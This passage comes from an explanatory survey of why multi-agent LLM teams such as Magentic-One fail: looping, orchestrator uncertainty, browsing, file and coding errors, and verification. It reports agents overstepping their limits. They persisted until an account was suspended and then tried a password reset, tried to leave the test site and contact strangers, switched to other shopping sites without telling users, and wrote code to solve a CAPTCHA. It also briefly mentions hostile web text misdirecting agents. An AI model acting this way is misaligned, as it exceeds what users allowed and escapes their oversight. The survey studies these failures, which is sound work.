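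"Persistent inefficient actions" means that agents keep using a strategy after it has failed. For example, they click the same parts of a page, repeat the same search or return to the wrong data set. During development, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to one of WebArena's sites. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password.

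A loop of this kind lasts only if several safeguards fail together. The specialist could try a different action, and the Orchestrator could change its instruction. If neither does, the stall counter should trigger a new plan, and that plan should differ from the old one. In the DVD run, all four safeguards failed at some point. A loop may therefore not be the fault of any single agent, and the code book doesn't assign it to one. Of its five examples of this code, one names WebSurfer, one names the Orchestrator and three name no particular agent.

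The ranking also reveals little about what causes failure. The researchers coded successful runs as well as failed ones, and one of the ten codes is "successful task completions". A coded problem, such as wasted turns, can therefore come from a run in which the team still found the answer.

GPT-4o also seems to have misread or invented some details. One example in the code book describes two agents opening order histories at the same time, but the system's agents take turns. Another describes users receiving progress notifications late, but the system gives its answer only at the end. Fourney and colleagues do not report checking the codes against human readers. The top two codes are probably real patterns, because they recur across all three benchmarks and match what people find when they read traces. The order of the rest is less certain.

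### When the decisive failure happens

Chen and colleagues found that Magentic-One's decisive failures fall mostly in the early steps of a run, while those of Captain-Agent, a system that assembles a new team for each task, are spread throughout. The researchers say this is because Magentic-One depends heavily on the Orchestrator's first decisions about how to divide the task and which agent to send. A mistake in those decisions may not become apparent until after several rounds of searching and re-planning.

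Early failures are hard to diagnose, as one would expect from the same delay. In Magentic-One runs whose decisive failure came in the first third, an automated method picked the right step only 8% of the time, compared with 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last.

The evidence for when failures begin is stronger than the evidence for why. Chen and colleagues blame an orchestrator or planner for only 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system, so WebSurfer may have caused many of the early failures in Magentic-One. On a strict reading of their definition, an early planning mistake would also rarely count as decisive, because the Orchestrator can always write a new plan.

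Barke and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran their diagnostic tool on 1,022 traces from MAST, a collection of runs from several multi-agent systems. The tool placed Magentic-One's critical failures late, although it used nearly the same definition, the first mistake from which the team did not recover. The tasks may have differed. But the human labels are the better evidence here, because the tool relies on a judge model, and if judge models tend to miss early errors, they will place critical failures later than they occurred.

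### An equation for losing track

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, blame orchestrators for about two-thirds of the failures in four systems, and they try to explain why with a model borrowed from physics. It follows one decision, the choice of which specialist to call next. If the orchestrator picks specialist i at step t with probability pᵢ(t), its uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

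H(t) = −Σ pᵢ(t) log₂ pᵢ(t)

The entropy of the orchestrator's choice is 0 if it is certain to pick a particular specialist, and 1 bit if it is equally likely to pick either of two. With seven specialists, as in the experiments, entropy cannot exceed log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits.

Zhu and colleagues propose that two forces act on this number. Uncertainty falls as the team resolves the task and rises as text piles up in the context. Their equation is

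H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the size of the swings in uncertainty at the start, which the researchers read as the difficulty of the task.
- γ is how fast the swings die away, which they read as efficiency in solving it.
- ω is how quickly the orchestrator alternates between exploring and settling.
- φ is the point in the swing at which the run begins, which depends on the wording of the request.
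- β is how strongly the growing context adds to the uncertainty.
- H₀ is the model's basic level of randomness, whatever the task.

The first term describes a weight on a spring that bounces less and less until it comes to rest. The argument for it is that earlier text keeps influencing a language model's choices, so the orchestrator overshoots before it settles, much as momentum carries a moving object past its target. The logarithm comes from diffusion, where the variance of a drifting cloud of particles grows in proportion to time and entropy grows with the logarithm of the variance.

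The fitted values for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are A = 2.87, γ = 0.94, ω = 1.11 and β = 0.87. With φ and H₀ set to zero for simplicity, the equation gives:

| Step | Task term | Context term | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Uncertainty falls for the first three steps, while the orchestrator works out what the task needs. After that, the fluctuations are almost gone, and the growing context raises uncertainty again.

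### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested orchestrators on 679 tasks, which they built by working backwards from known answers. This let them place checkpoints along the way. Each orchestrator had up to 20 steps to direct seven specialists, which ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A task counted as a success only if the team passed every checkpoint. They tested about 25 models from 2025 or earlier and fitted the equation to six of them, using the first six steps of each run.

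| Orchestrator | Tasks completed | Checkpoints passed | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 53.3% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 60.8% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.7% | 42.9% | 1.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 36.6% | 0.94 |
| Grok-4 | 24.5% | 42.7% | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 25.1% | not fitted |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 31.6% | not fitted |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both reason at length before they act, and both did badly. Zhu and colleagues call this the "Reasoning Trap". They argue that the model's reasoning fills its context and draws attention away from the instructions and the specialists' reports. Comparisons between reasoning settings of the same model support part of this. When they lowered GPT-5's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of checkpoints it passed rose from 25.1% to 30.2%, and it used about 69% fewer tokens. Qwen3-Max also did better with its reasoning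 switched off.

These results show that more reasoning can hurt an orchestrator, but they don't explain why. Attention is one possible reason, but the researchers did not measure where the models' attention went. Scoring is another, since a model that already knows a fact and skips the lookup may miss a checkpoint. More reasoning doesn't always hurt. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and it completed the most tasks. In Magentic-One itself, using o1-preview for planning and coding raised the GAIA score.

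### Does the physics hold up?

The equation fits the data closely, but it has six adjustable numbers and the main fits cover six steps, so it can pass near almost any six averages. Zhu and colleagues also tried a harder test, fitting 12-step runs in which the system compressed the orchestrator's memory. They found that success at each step fell as entropy rose (correlation −0.73). But any quantity that rises during a run will correlate with one that falls, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty causes the errors.

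The equation also puts no upper limit on entropy, which cannot exceed 2.81 bits. With DeepSeek-V3.1's β of 1.37 and a baseline of zero, the context term alone passes that maximum at step 7, one step after the fitted data end.

β doesn't consistently predict how well a model copes as the context grows, though it should if the fitted numbers had their physical meanings. Claude and Gemini fit the prediction, but DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest β of the six models and still passed more checkpoints than GPT-4.1, whose β equals Gemini's.

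An experiment where the researchers replaced the specialists' outputs with correct evidence casts further doubt on these interpretations. The correct evidence should have made the tasks easier, yet γ, the supposed measure of efficiency, fell from 1.56 to 0.10. The initial swings shrank from 3.16 to 0.49, which the researchers take as proof that errors in the specialists' reports cause much of the uncertainty. But the smaller swings also fade more slowly, so by step 2 they would be about 0.40 bits with correct evidence, compared with 0.14 without it.

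The data also may not measure the orchestrators' uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues show entropy rising by pooling the choices of all the models they tested. At step 1, 68% of the calls go to one specialist and 30% to another, for an entropy of about 1 bit. By step 6, the calls are spread over all seven specialists, for about 2.7 bits. But different tasks need different specialists by the sixth step, so the pooled choices would spread out even if every orchestrator were certain each time. A better test would pause a single run at each step, ask the orchestrator for its next choice many times, and count how often the answer changed.

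## How does the web-browsing agent go wrong?

WebSurfer turns the Orchestrator's instructions into actions on a web page, such as clicks, searches and typed text. It can choose the wrong action, perform the right one without effect, or misread the result. Websites also fail, and in a trace their failures can look like WebSurfer's.

### From one instruction to one action

Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer._multimodal_web_surfer* shows how WebSurfer worked in late 2024. Suppose the Orchestrator tells it to open the Sunday timetable on a swimming pool's website:

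1. The software finds the page's interactive elements, such as links, buttons and text boxes. It takes a screenshot, draws a coloured box around each visible element and numbers the boxes.
2. The software writes a prompt to go with the screenshot. The prompt lists the name and role of every numbered element, then the interactive elements above and below the visible area, then the available tools.
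3. WebSurfer's model reads the prompt, the screenshot and the conversation so far. It either answers in words or requests an action, such as a click on element 14. If it requests several actions at once, the software performs only the first.
4. The software finds element 14, scrolls to it and clicks the centre of its box. It then waits a few seconds for the page to load.
5. The software fills in a standard report: "I clicked 'Sunday timetable'", the page's title and address, how far down the page the browser is, and the text it recognises in a new screenshot. It sends this to the team with the screenshot.

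The model writes the report itself only when it answers a question or summarises a page.

### What can fail at each point

The prompt describes content outside the visible area only if WebSurfer can click it or type into it. If the Sunday opening times are ordinary text further down the page, the prompt omits them. To find them, WebSurfer has to scroll down or use its tool for reading the whole page, and it may do neither.

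This problem persisted in the successor system, whose WebSurfer derives from the original. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had 12 people try the newer system. Four were disappointed that it collected only the first options to appear and did not scroll for more. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, got five of the six, and decided that was probably good enough.

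WebSurfer may also choose the wrong element, as in the DVD run, where it opened the FedEx calculator when told to look up DHL. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a more recent browsing agent that clicked neighbouring elements, missed small drop-down menus, and treated filters as applied when they were not. Before WebSurfer's model sees a screenshot, the software shrinks it to 85% of its size, which makes small print harder to read.

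A model can misread a page even when the right content is in view. One Magentic-UI user asked for prices on a weekend day and got Monday's, much like the misread column in the swimming pool run. Summaries can also leave things out. In a later version, described in Microsoft's *autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer*, each report includes text taken directly from the page, but the function that fetches this text returns only the first 50 lines by default, so on a long page it may miss the line the team needs.

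A failed action can look like a success because the software writes its report, such as "I clicked 'Search'", before it clicks. If the click causes a software error, an error message replaces the report. But if a pop-up is covering the button, or the site ignores the click, there may be no error and the report stays unchanged. Only the new screenshot then shows whether anything happened, and WebSurfer cannot compare it with the previous one because the software removes old screenshots from its context and keeps only the text.

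Blame for repeated searches is harder to assign to one agent. The code book from Fourney and colleagues includes examples of WebSurfer repeating a failed search without changing the query, and of agents returning to hotel booking pages despite the message "No results found". WebSurfer takes one action per instruction, so it normally repeats a search only when the Orchestrator repeats an instruction. But if the instruction only names the information to find, WebSurfer chooses the search terms and could change them.

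### Actions that WebSurfer could not take

The original WebSurfer could not hover over, drag or resize anything. These limits mattered on maps, and the inability to hover would also matter on any menu that opens only on hover. It could not watch videos either, but it could often read a transcript or captions instead. Microsoft had also written tools for scrolling a box within a page, such as a long list in a side panel, but the late-2024 code did not offer them to the model.

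Some of these limits remain in the later version of WebSurfer, though other tools have overcome them:

| Action | WebSurfer, 2024 | Later AutoGen version | Other browser tools for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover over an element | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drag an element | No | No | Yes |
| Answer questions about a video | No | No | Yes |

The last column combines two toolkits. *Interaction*, from the documentation for Playwright, the software WebSurfer uses to control its browser, covers hovering and dragging. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.toolkits.async_browser_toolkit* includes hovering, questions about videos and a search for text within a page, which the original WebSurfer lacked.

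Magentic-UI's WebSurfer has more actions than the original, but one participant found that it still struggled with maps. Mozannar and colleagues also tested it on WebGames, a set of 53 small browser challenges, such as finding a secret option in a menu. They added tools for uploading files, right-clicking and holding down the mouse button for this test. The system completed 45.5% of the challenges, while people completed 95.7%.

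When a page requires an action that WebSurfer does not have, it cannot complete the step, no matter what its model outputs. The failure would still appear under WebSurfer's name in a trace, but fixing it requires a new tool.

### When the website is at fault

A website may not have the information the agent needs, may require a login, or may have changed since someone wrote the question. It may also block automated visitors. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from programs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that some sites, including Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, now intermittently show a CAPTCHA or deny access when they suspect automation.

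*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) proposes a rule for dividing responsibility. If an agent invents an incorrect input for a tool, the agent is at fault. If the request is valid but the outside service is unavailable, the cause is external. If the service returns a malformed reply and the agent fails to check it, the cause may be mixed.

An investigator needs evidence to apply this rule, and a trace often lacks it. Suppose WebSurfer reports that it cannot find a pool's Sunday opening times. The site may not publish them, a pop-up may have covered them, or WebSurfer may have stopped scrolling too soon. Its report could be the same in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Who&When annotators therefore had to check the browsing history and visit each website to see whether the information was there. Annotating the 184 runs took three people about 84 hours in total.

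Even visiting the site may not settle the question, because the site can change over time and differ between networks. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that in 13 of its 100 tasks on live websites, the benchmark's answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. The paper recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer. For a Magentic-One run, the best evidence would be the screenshot WebSurfer received, but the late-2024 software did not save screenshots unless a developer turned that option on.

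The annotators always had to name an agent, so a blocked or missing page could count as WebSurfer's error. This may explain part of WebSurfer's large share of the blame.

An agent should be able to handle temporary website faults. *WAREX* (2025) injects network and server errors between an agent and a website, and the agent is expected to refresh the page as a person would. An agent that gives up at the first error page is partly responsible for the failure.

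Refreshing rarely helps against a site that blocks automated visitors. In *BrowserForge* (2026), 9% of runs ended with the agent blocked. The agent recognised the block, but the automated grader still counted the run as a failure. *Emergence WebVoyager* argues that expecting agents to get past CAPTCHAs by themselves is unrealistic and ethically problematic. The team can look for the information elsewhere, which is a planning decision, or ask the user for help. Magentic-UI can hand CAPTCHAs to the user, but two of the 12 participants could not get past some of them either.

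### The incidents Microsoft observed

Fourney and colleagues saw agents take several risky steps during development. They do not include the traces, so readers cannot be sure which agent decided on each step, but the system's design gives some clues.

Repeated logins got the team's WebArena account suspended. The original fault was in the set-up, but the persistence looks like a planning failure, because WebSurfer takes one action per instruction and the Orchestrator probably kept ordering new attempts. The agents then tried to reset the password. Either agent could be at fault for this, since the Orchestrator may have ordered the reset, or WebSurfer may have followed a password-reset link when told to log in.

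In another incident, some agents noticed that WebArena's "Reddit" forum was not Reddit and tried to go to the real site, but network restrictions stopped them. The forum runs on a program called Postmill and contains posts copied from Reddit. WebSurfer had read the page correctly, so trying to leave the test site was a planning error, which the benchmark's misleading name for the forum encouraged. The researchers then added a note to the prompt explaining what the site was.

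WebSurfer only occasionally detected the difference, which Fourney and colleagues took as a sign that a fake website could fool it. On this benchmark, however, WebSurfer would have been more likely to finish the task if it had never detected the difference.

Some newer agents also switch away from the assigned site without telling the user. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, found agents that ordered through DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead of Uber Eats, or sent a contact message on another site instead of submitting a rental application on Zillow.

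Magentic-One's agents tried to email textbook authors and recruit help on social media. Deciding to ask a stranger for help is part of planning, even if the message would have gone out through the browser. The agents also accepted cookie notices and terms of use without asking anyone, though they did refuse CAPTCHAs. WebSurfer may well have made the choice to accept, because such notices appear unexpectedly and a plan would seldom mention them.

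Hostile text on a web page can also misdirect a team, because WebSurfer's model reads it along with the Orchestrator's instructions. Magentic-UI reduces these risks without needing to know which agent is at fault. Before any agent acts, it checks whether the action could be irreversible or harmful, and if so asks the user to approve it.

### What recent studies count

Several studies from 2026 sort the failures of web agents by cause. They mostly examine agents without a separate orchestrator, so their figures cover planning as well as browsing. *WebNavigator* (2026) covers every failed run of an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro on several of WebArena's sites, while *GTA* (2026) covers a sample of failures on long tasks, many of which require several websites. The table compares these two with three of the studies already mentioned.

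| Study | What the researchers counted | Agent's errors | Website or benchmark faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenWebRL* | 100 failed runs on live sites | 13% wrong clicks and similar errors | 51% access and loading problems |
| *WebFovea* | 100 tasks on live sites, about 55 of them solved | About 13 tasks, including some with CAPTCHAs | 29 tasks |
| *BrowserForge* | All runs, including successes | 71% unproductive repetition | 9% blocked access |
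| *WebNavigator* | All failed runs on WebArena sites | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| *GTA* | 100 failed tasks | 90% did not reach every page needed | No figure |

The share of failures attributed to websites depends heavily on the set-up. *OpenWebRL* took its sample from runs without a stealth browser service, which helps an agent avoid bot detection, so many sites probably blocked the agent. Bot defences should matter much less on WebArena, which uses self-hosted copies of websites. The 19.8% for WebArena includes ambiguous or wrong reference answers as well as unexpected behaviour by the sites.

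The studies also seem to disagree about whether agents fail to find the right page or fail once they are there. In *WebNavigator*, 58.7% of failures happened on the right page, where the agent gave a wrong answer, missed a condition, used the wrong format or misjudged whether it had finished. It chose the wrong page in 12.4% of failures and ran out of steps in 9.1%. In *GTA*, agents did not reach every page they needed in 90% of the failed tasks. They often stopped after finding part of the evidence, or relied on a site's search box with a poorly worded query.

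The difference probably comes from the tasks and the agents' tools. *WebNavigator* gives its agent a system that retrieves the target page and finds a path to it, so most of the remaining errors are in reading and judgement. Many *GTA* tasks need evidence from two or more sites, and an agent that misses one of them fails the task.

*WebXSkill* (2026), which gives agents ready-made sequences of browser actions, found a pattern closer to *WebNavigator*'s. Its agents most often failed by completing the steps correctly and then reporting the wrong answer. *PersonaTrail* (2026) attributes 62% to 96% of failures to navigation, depending on the model. But it tests whether agents can use stored information about a user, and its only other main failure category is faulty memory, so a misread page would probably count as a navigation failure too.

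The agent in *BrowserForge* repeated itself much as Magentic-One's does. It clicked repeatedly, went back repeatedly or ended the run by scrolling. The researchers think it lacked feedback that its actions were not working, rather than the skill to do something else. This fits the reports from Magentic-One's WebSurfer, which describe an attempted click in the same words whether or not it had any effect.

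### Do newer models still make these errors?

Newer models make fewer of these errors but still make the same kinds. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI's WebSurfer alone on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites. It completed 72.2% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 82.2% with o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025.

Stronger models can also make better use of detailed information about a page. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared agents given a page's full HTML with agents given a simplified outline. With the HTML, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors in selecting and operating page elements, while the weaker gpt-oss-20b made more. The study counted only actions that produced a software error, so it would have missed a successful click on the wrong link.

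*ClawBench* found many failures in models from 2026. In one set of failures it broke down, bot defences stopped the agent in eight cases, and the agent quit before submitting a form in seven. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest of the eight models tested, often reached the right site and then stalled. A Claude Sonnet model recognised a CAPTCHA on PayPal but could not continue, and on another site it spent part of its budget writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA.

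Better models should make fewer reading and clicking errors, but they cannot fix websites that lack the needed information or block automated visitors. As browsing improves, these website problems will probably account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

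## How do file handling, coding and checking go wrong?

Mistakes with files and programs often appear in a trace under the wrong agent's name, or as an ordinary answer with no error message. This can make them hard to track down, even though files and programs are more predictable than websites. A PDF does not block visitors as a website can, and the same program usually gives the same result with the same data. Catching these mistakes depends on checks, and no agent in Magentic-One has checking as its main job.

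### What FileSurfer cannot read

FileSurfer works from a Markdown version of each file. Fourney and colleagues explain that it therefore cannot answer questions about a document's figures, layout or visual style. Audio files go through a speech transcriber, so no agent in the team can answer questions about music or other non-speech sounds. Some GAIA questions require these skills.

Suppose the swimming pool timetable is a PDF that prints pools with step-free access in green. FileSurfer receives a Markdown version, which has the names and times but no colours. If the Orchestrator asks which pools are in green, FileSurfer may reply that it cannot tell, which at least warns the team, or it may guess. A guess looks like any other answer in the trace, so an investigator has to compare the original PDF with the text FileSurfer received to find the fault.

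FileSurfer previews local files, according to Microsoft's *autogen_ext.agents.file_surfer*, so another agent has to download an online document first. A failed download may go unnoticed until FileSurfer cannot find the file.

Microsoft later added an agent, VideoSurfer, to do some of the missing work. It answers questions about a local video by taking screenshots and transcribing the sound (*Source code for autogen_ext.agents.video_surfer._video_surfer*). It probably still couldn't answer a question about a melody.

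### Programs that rely on earlier programs

The original Coder wrote a complete new program for every request, even to fix one line, so each fix could break parts that already worked. This approach also made it a poor fit for existing software spread over many files.

Sometimes the Coder's new program failed because it called a function defined only in an earlier one. For example, the Coder might write a function called `read_timetable` early in a run. Several turns later, when the Orchestrator asks for a count of the pools, the Coder might write a short program that calls `read_timetable` without defining it. The old program is still in the Coder's context, but the new one runs separately, so Python stops with an error. Fourney and colleagues suggest a design like a Jupyter notebook, where new code can use earlier code. AutoGen already supported this, but the 2024 team did not use it.

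The error message from the Coder's mistake would appear under the ComputerTerminal's name. The ComputerTerminal has few ways to go wrong by itself. It cannot run code that needs an API key (a password for an online service) or an outside database, but that is a limit of the set-up.

An error message may not indicate a mistake. In the 2024 experiments, each task started in a fresh container, an isolated environment without the software that agents had installed for earlier tasks. If a program needed a missing library, the team had to see it fail, install the library and run it again. Counting error messages would therefore record a failure where the team was working normally.

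| What the trace shows | Agent named at that step | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| A confident answer about a chart | FileSurfer | The conversion to text, and a guess by FileSurfer's model |
| A missing file | FileSurfer | A failed download, or a false entry in the task ledger |
| An undefined function | ComputerTerminal | Coder |
| A missing library | ComputerTerminal | The fresh container |
| The same error several times | ComputerTerminal | Coder, or an Orchestrator that repeats its request |
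| A wrong number and no error | ComputerTerminal | The Coder's reasoning, or another specialist's data |

A wrong number, as in the coin puzzle, is the hardest of these failures to catch. Such failures are common in other teams too. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures were outputs that looked plausible but were unusable, and that triggered no system error.

### Who checks the work?

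The Orchestrator is mainly responsible for checking. "Insufficient verification steps", the second most common label in Microsoft's count of error types, covers tasks that the team marked complete without proper checks. In one example from the code book, the Orchestrator ended a task without verifying the necessary criteria. In another, the team did not check a data set, and errors carried over into later analysis.

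In a trace with this fault, a specialist reports a result, and the orchestrator marks the request as met in the next progress ledger without first instructing any agent to confirm the result. The swimming pool run ends this way.

The Orchestrator is badly placed to judge work it delegated. It wrote the plan, so if the plan omits a condition, its check may omit that condition too. It also relies on the specialists' reports, which can present a misreading as fact. In the default team, the Orchestrator runs on the same model as the specialists, so it may accept the same wrong reasoning they did.

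An agent's checks may not help even when it runs them. The labelling guide in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of command-line agents, allows for two such cases. A check can expose an error that the agent then fails to notice, or it can pass after testing only one of the task's requirements. If the Orchestrator had asked WebSurfer to confirm that Castle and Station open before 7 a.m., WebSurfer could have read the Saturday column again and said yes, leaving a successful check and a wrong answer in the trace.

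### The 2024 ablation study

An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time and measures how much worse the system does. Fourney and colleagues ran one on GAIA's 165 validation questions, using the GPT-4o team. They first replaced the Orchestrator with a simple one from AutoGen that only chose which agent would act next, without ledgers, a plan, explicit instructions, progress tracking or loop detection. In the other tests, they kept the original Orchestrator and removed specialists.

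| Change to the team | Fall in performance | Questions solved, if the full team solved 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple orchestrator without ledgers | 31% | 38 |
| No FileSurfer | 39% | 34 |
| No WebSurfer | Between 21% and 39% | 34 to 43 |
| No Coder or ComputerTerminal | 21% | 43 |

The percentages must be relative falls, because the GPT-4o team solved only about a third of GAIA's questions and could not have lost 39 percentage points. To show the scale, the last column assumes that the full team scored exactly one third. Fourney and colleagues give a single figure for the Coder and the ComputerTerminal, and seem to have removed them together, since neither is much use without the other.

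FileSurfer mattered most on the middle difficulty level, which has the most questions and many attached files, and WebSurfer mattered most on the easiest. The researchers also grouped the questions by the tools that human annotators had needed: a browser, code, a file viewer or none. When a specialist was removed, the team usually did worse on the questions that called for it.

When an agent was removed, the others sometimes worked around its absence. On one task that seemed to require running a program, a team without Coder or ComputerTerminal got the right answer by having FileSurfer read the code and work out what it would print. On another task, a team without FileSurfer needed to read a PDF, so the agents looked for a PDF viewer online. Because of such workarounds, the drops in performance understate how much work each specialist did in the full team.

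A large fall in score when an agent is removed shows that the agent is important, but not that it is at fault when runs fail. Suppose 40 questions come with a file, and the team can solve 10 of them without FileSurfer. With an excellent FileSurfer, the team might solve 38, so it would fail on only two and lose 28 correct answers if FileSurfer were removed. With a poor one, the team might solve 15, so it would fail on 25 but lose only five correct answers. FileSurfer's 39% fall is therefore evidence that it often did its job.

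The 31% for the Orchestrator needs similar care because the simple replacement lacked several features at once. The result doesn't show how much the ledgers contributed, as opposed to planning or clear instructions. The ranking of the specialists is also uncertain. With 165 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 11 questions either way, more than the gap between the largest and smallest falls in the table.

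### Adding a verifier

The ablation could not measure the value of a dedicated checker, because the team had none to remove. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later added checking to other teams in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which includes verification as a category of failure. They gave a Verifier agent to a team built with AG2, an agent framework, and the team improved significantly with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4. The success rate of ChatDev, a team modelled on a software company, rose from 25.0% to 40.6% on programming tasks after they added a review loop.

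ChatDev had agents that reviewed code, but their reviews could be superficial. In one case, a chess program passed review because it compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues also found verification faults in successful runs, so a missing check does not by itself explain why a run failed.

The experiment closest to Magentic-One's kind of work is by Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*. They added a verifier, DeepVerifier, to a team that browses, reads files and runs code, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model. It works in three stages:

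1. One agent summarises the trace, compares it with a list of common failures, and writes up to three questions about doubtful claims, such as whether a source really gives a certain figure.
2. A second agent looks up the answers.
3. A third agent scores the team's answer from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 sends the team back to try again, with advice on what to change.

On GAIA's validation questions, the team's accuracy rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% after four rounds, then fell to about 59% by the tenth. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points on questions that needed the web, but by less than three on the rest, which include file and reasoning tasks. A verifier can look up a claim about a web page, but it may have no source against which to check a doubtful calculation. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on the whole set rose by only three points.

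Wan and colleagues also tested how well different checkers judged answers to the web questions. Their percentages correspond to 90 answers, 42 wrong and 48 right:

| Checker | Wrong answers caught, of 42 | Right answers rejected, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model without web access | 6 | 0 |
| Agent with web access, checking the whole task | 20 | 3 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |

The judge model caught obvious problems, such as a program that had crashed, but accepted most wrong answers that looked reasonable. The agent with web access tended to solve the whole task again, and could repeat the original error. DeepVerifier's targeted questions caught more errors, but it also rejected about one right answer in five. These rejections explain the decline after the fourth round. By then the team had fixed most of the errors it could fix, but the verifier was still sending back right answers, and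 the team changed some of them to wrong ones.

A verifier can also change which agent gets the blame. Under the rule that a checker is responsible for errors it should have caught, the 12 wrong answers that DeepVerifier accepted could count against it, even though other agents made the original mistakes.

### A small gain from checking alone

Systems with a verifier usually have other improvements too, so checking may explain little of a higher score. Dastidar (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a company's test of its own product, Leni, on 400 spreadsheet tasks. The full system solved 91.25% of the tasks, while its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 80.25% on its own. Verification accounted for only 1.5 of those 11 percentage points. Most of the rest came from better prompts and software around the model.

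Leni's check is meant to catch silent errors. The model writes formulas with a tool that does not calculate them, so it gets no results back. The office program LibreOffice then calculates every cell, and a small model trained for the task compares the values with the request. The check flagged about a fifth of the faulty spreadsheets, and about three-quarters of those (six) were repaired as a result.

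When Claude checked its own spreadsheets instead, the number of repairs fell from six to two. Dastidar takes this to suggest that the checker should be independent of the agent that did the work, which would count against letting the Orchestrator judge a team that runs on the same model. But the numbers are tiny, and the small model had special training, which may explain the difference equally well.

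### When checking does harm

Dastidar also gives a formula for when checking pays off. Let p be the chance that a piece of work is right before the check. The checker catches a share c of the errors, and the team repairs a share r of those it catches. The checker also wrongly flags a share f of the correct work, and the attempt to fix it does damage in a share b of those cases. After the check, the chance that the work is right is

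p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

so checking helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb

DeepVerifier's results give c = 30/42, or about 0.71, and f = 10/48, or about 0.21. Before any check, 53% of the answers were right, so the condition becomes 0.33r > 0.11b. The verifier helps unless a retry is at least three times as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

If a team with the same verifier were right 90% of the time, about the level of recent GAIA leaders, the condition would become 0.07r > 0.19b. A retry would then have to be at least 2.6 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A newer model would probably make a better verifier, but false alarms still matter more as teams improve, because there are more right answers to spoil. Leni's check caught few errors but could still help, because Dastidar found no case in which a false alarm damaged correct work.

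Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, observed this kind of damage in ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer before the team settles on one. They compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school mathematics problems, using GPT-4.1. The team corrected six wrong answers but replaced 36 right ones with wrong ones. In one example, the agents' discussion still contained the right answer, but the final output did not.

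Discussion can help on other tasks. ChatEval scored 22 percentage points higher than a single agent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, perhaps because agents can check many of these instructions by reading the answer. On GAIA, however, it solved only one more of the 165 questions than the single agent and used about four times as many tokens. Fu and colleagues ran the GAIA test only once, so that gain may be due to chance.

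Extra recovery steps have similar risks. In *ChromaFlow* (2026), a set-up with more error recovery solved fewer of GAIA's easiest questions and had more tool failures and a higher estimated cost. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a system for managing computer networks with a separate verifier agent. The system allows only one round of repair because repeated changes could do harm.

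### Checking against recorded evidence

Verifiers do much better when they have a correct result to check against. The verifier in *Gaia2* (2026) compares an agent's actions with a reference solution, and agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. A team working for a user has no reference solution, so its verifier has to work out what to check.

An agent that doesn't know a task's rules can't make up for it by writing more checks. *Veritas* (2026) studies agents that write their own verification programs. On a set of dialogue tasks, the researchers removed the component that supplies rules the task leaves unstated, and a score for agreement with the correct verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.47. When they removed the component that turns evidence into verdicts, the score fell to 0.25, and the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work than before.

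*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes letting ordinary software decide whether a run may end. For every claim the task requires, the team must cite a receipt, which is a record of a successful tool call. The receipt must concern the right subject, property and date. The software also repeats any calculation and compares the results. If anything is missing or does not match, the run continues.

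In the swimming pool run, this check would have blocked the answer at step 10, because there was no receipt for step-free access. It would have caught the wrong day only if the receipt recorded the column heading rather than WebSurfer's reading of it. The method also needs a reliable list of the task's requirements. If the Orchestrator drew up the list from its faulty plan, the software would not reject Harbour, which opens early on Sundays but has steps at the entrance.

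## When does the fault lie in the communication between agents?

A Magentic-One agent can use what another agent has found only if a message passes it on, and messages can go wrong in several ways. If the Orchestrator asks WebSurfer for "the early opening times" without naming a day, WebSurfer has to guess. A report can leave out something the sender knew. A specialist that cannot follow an instruction may do something else without saying so. An agent that receives a false statement may accept it and pass it on.

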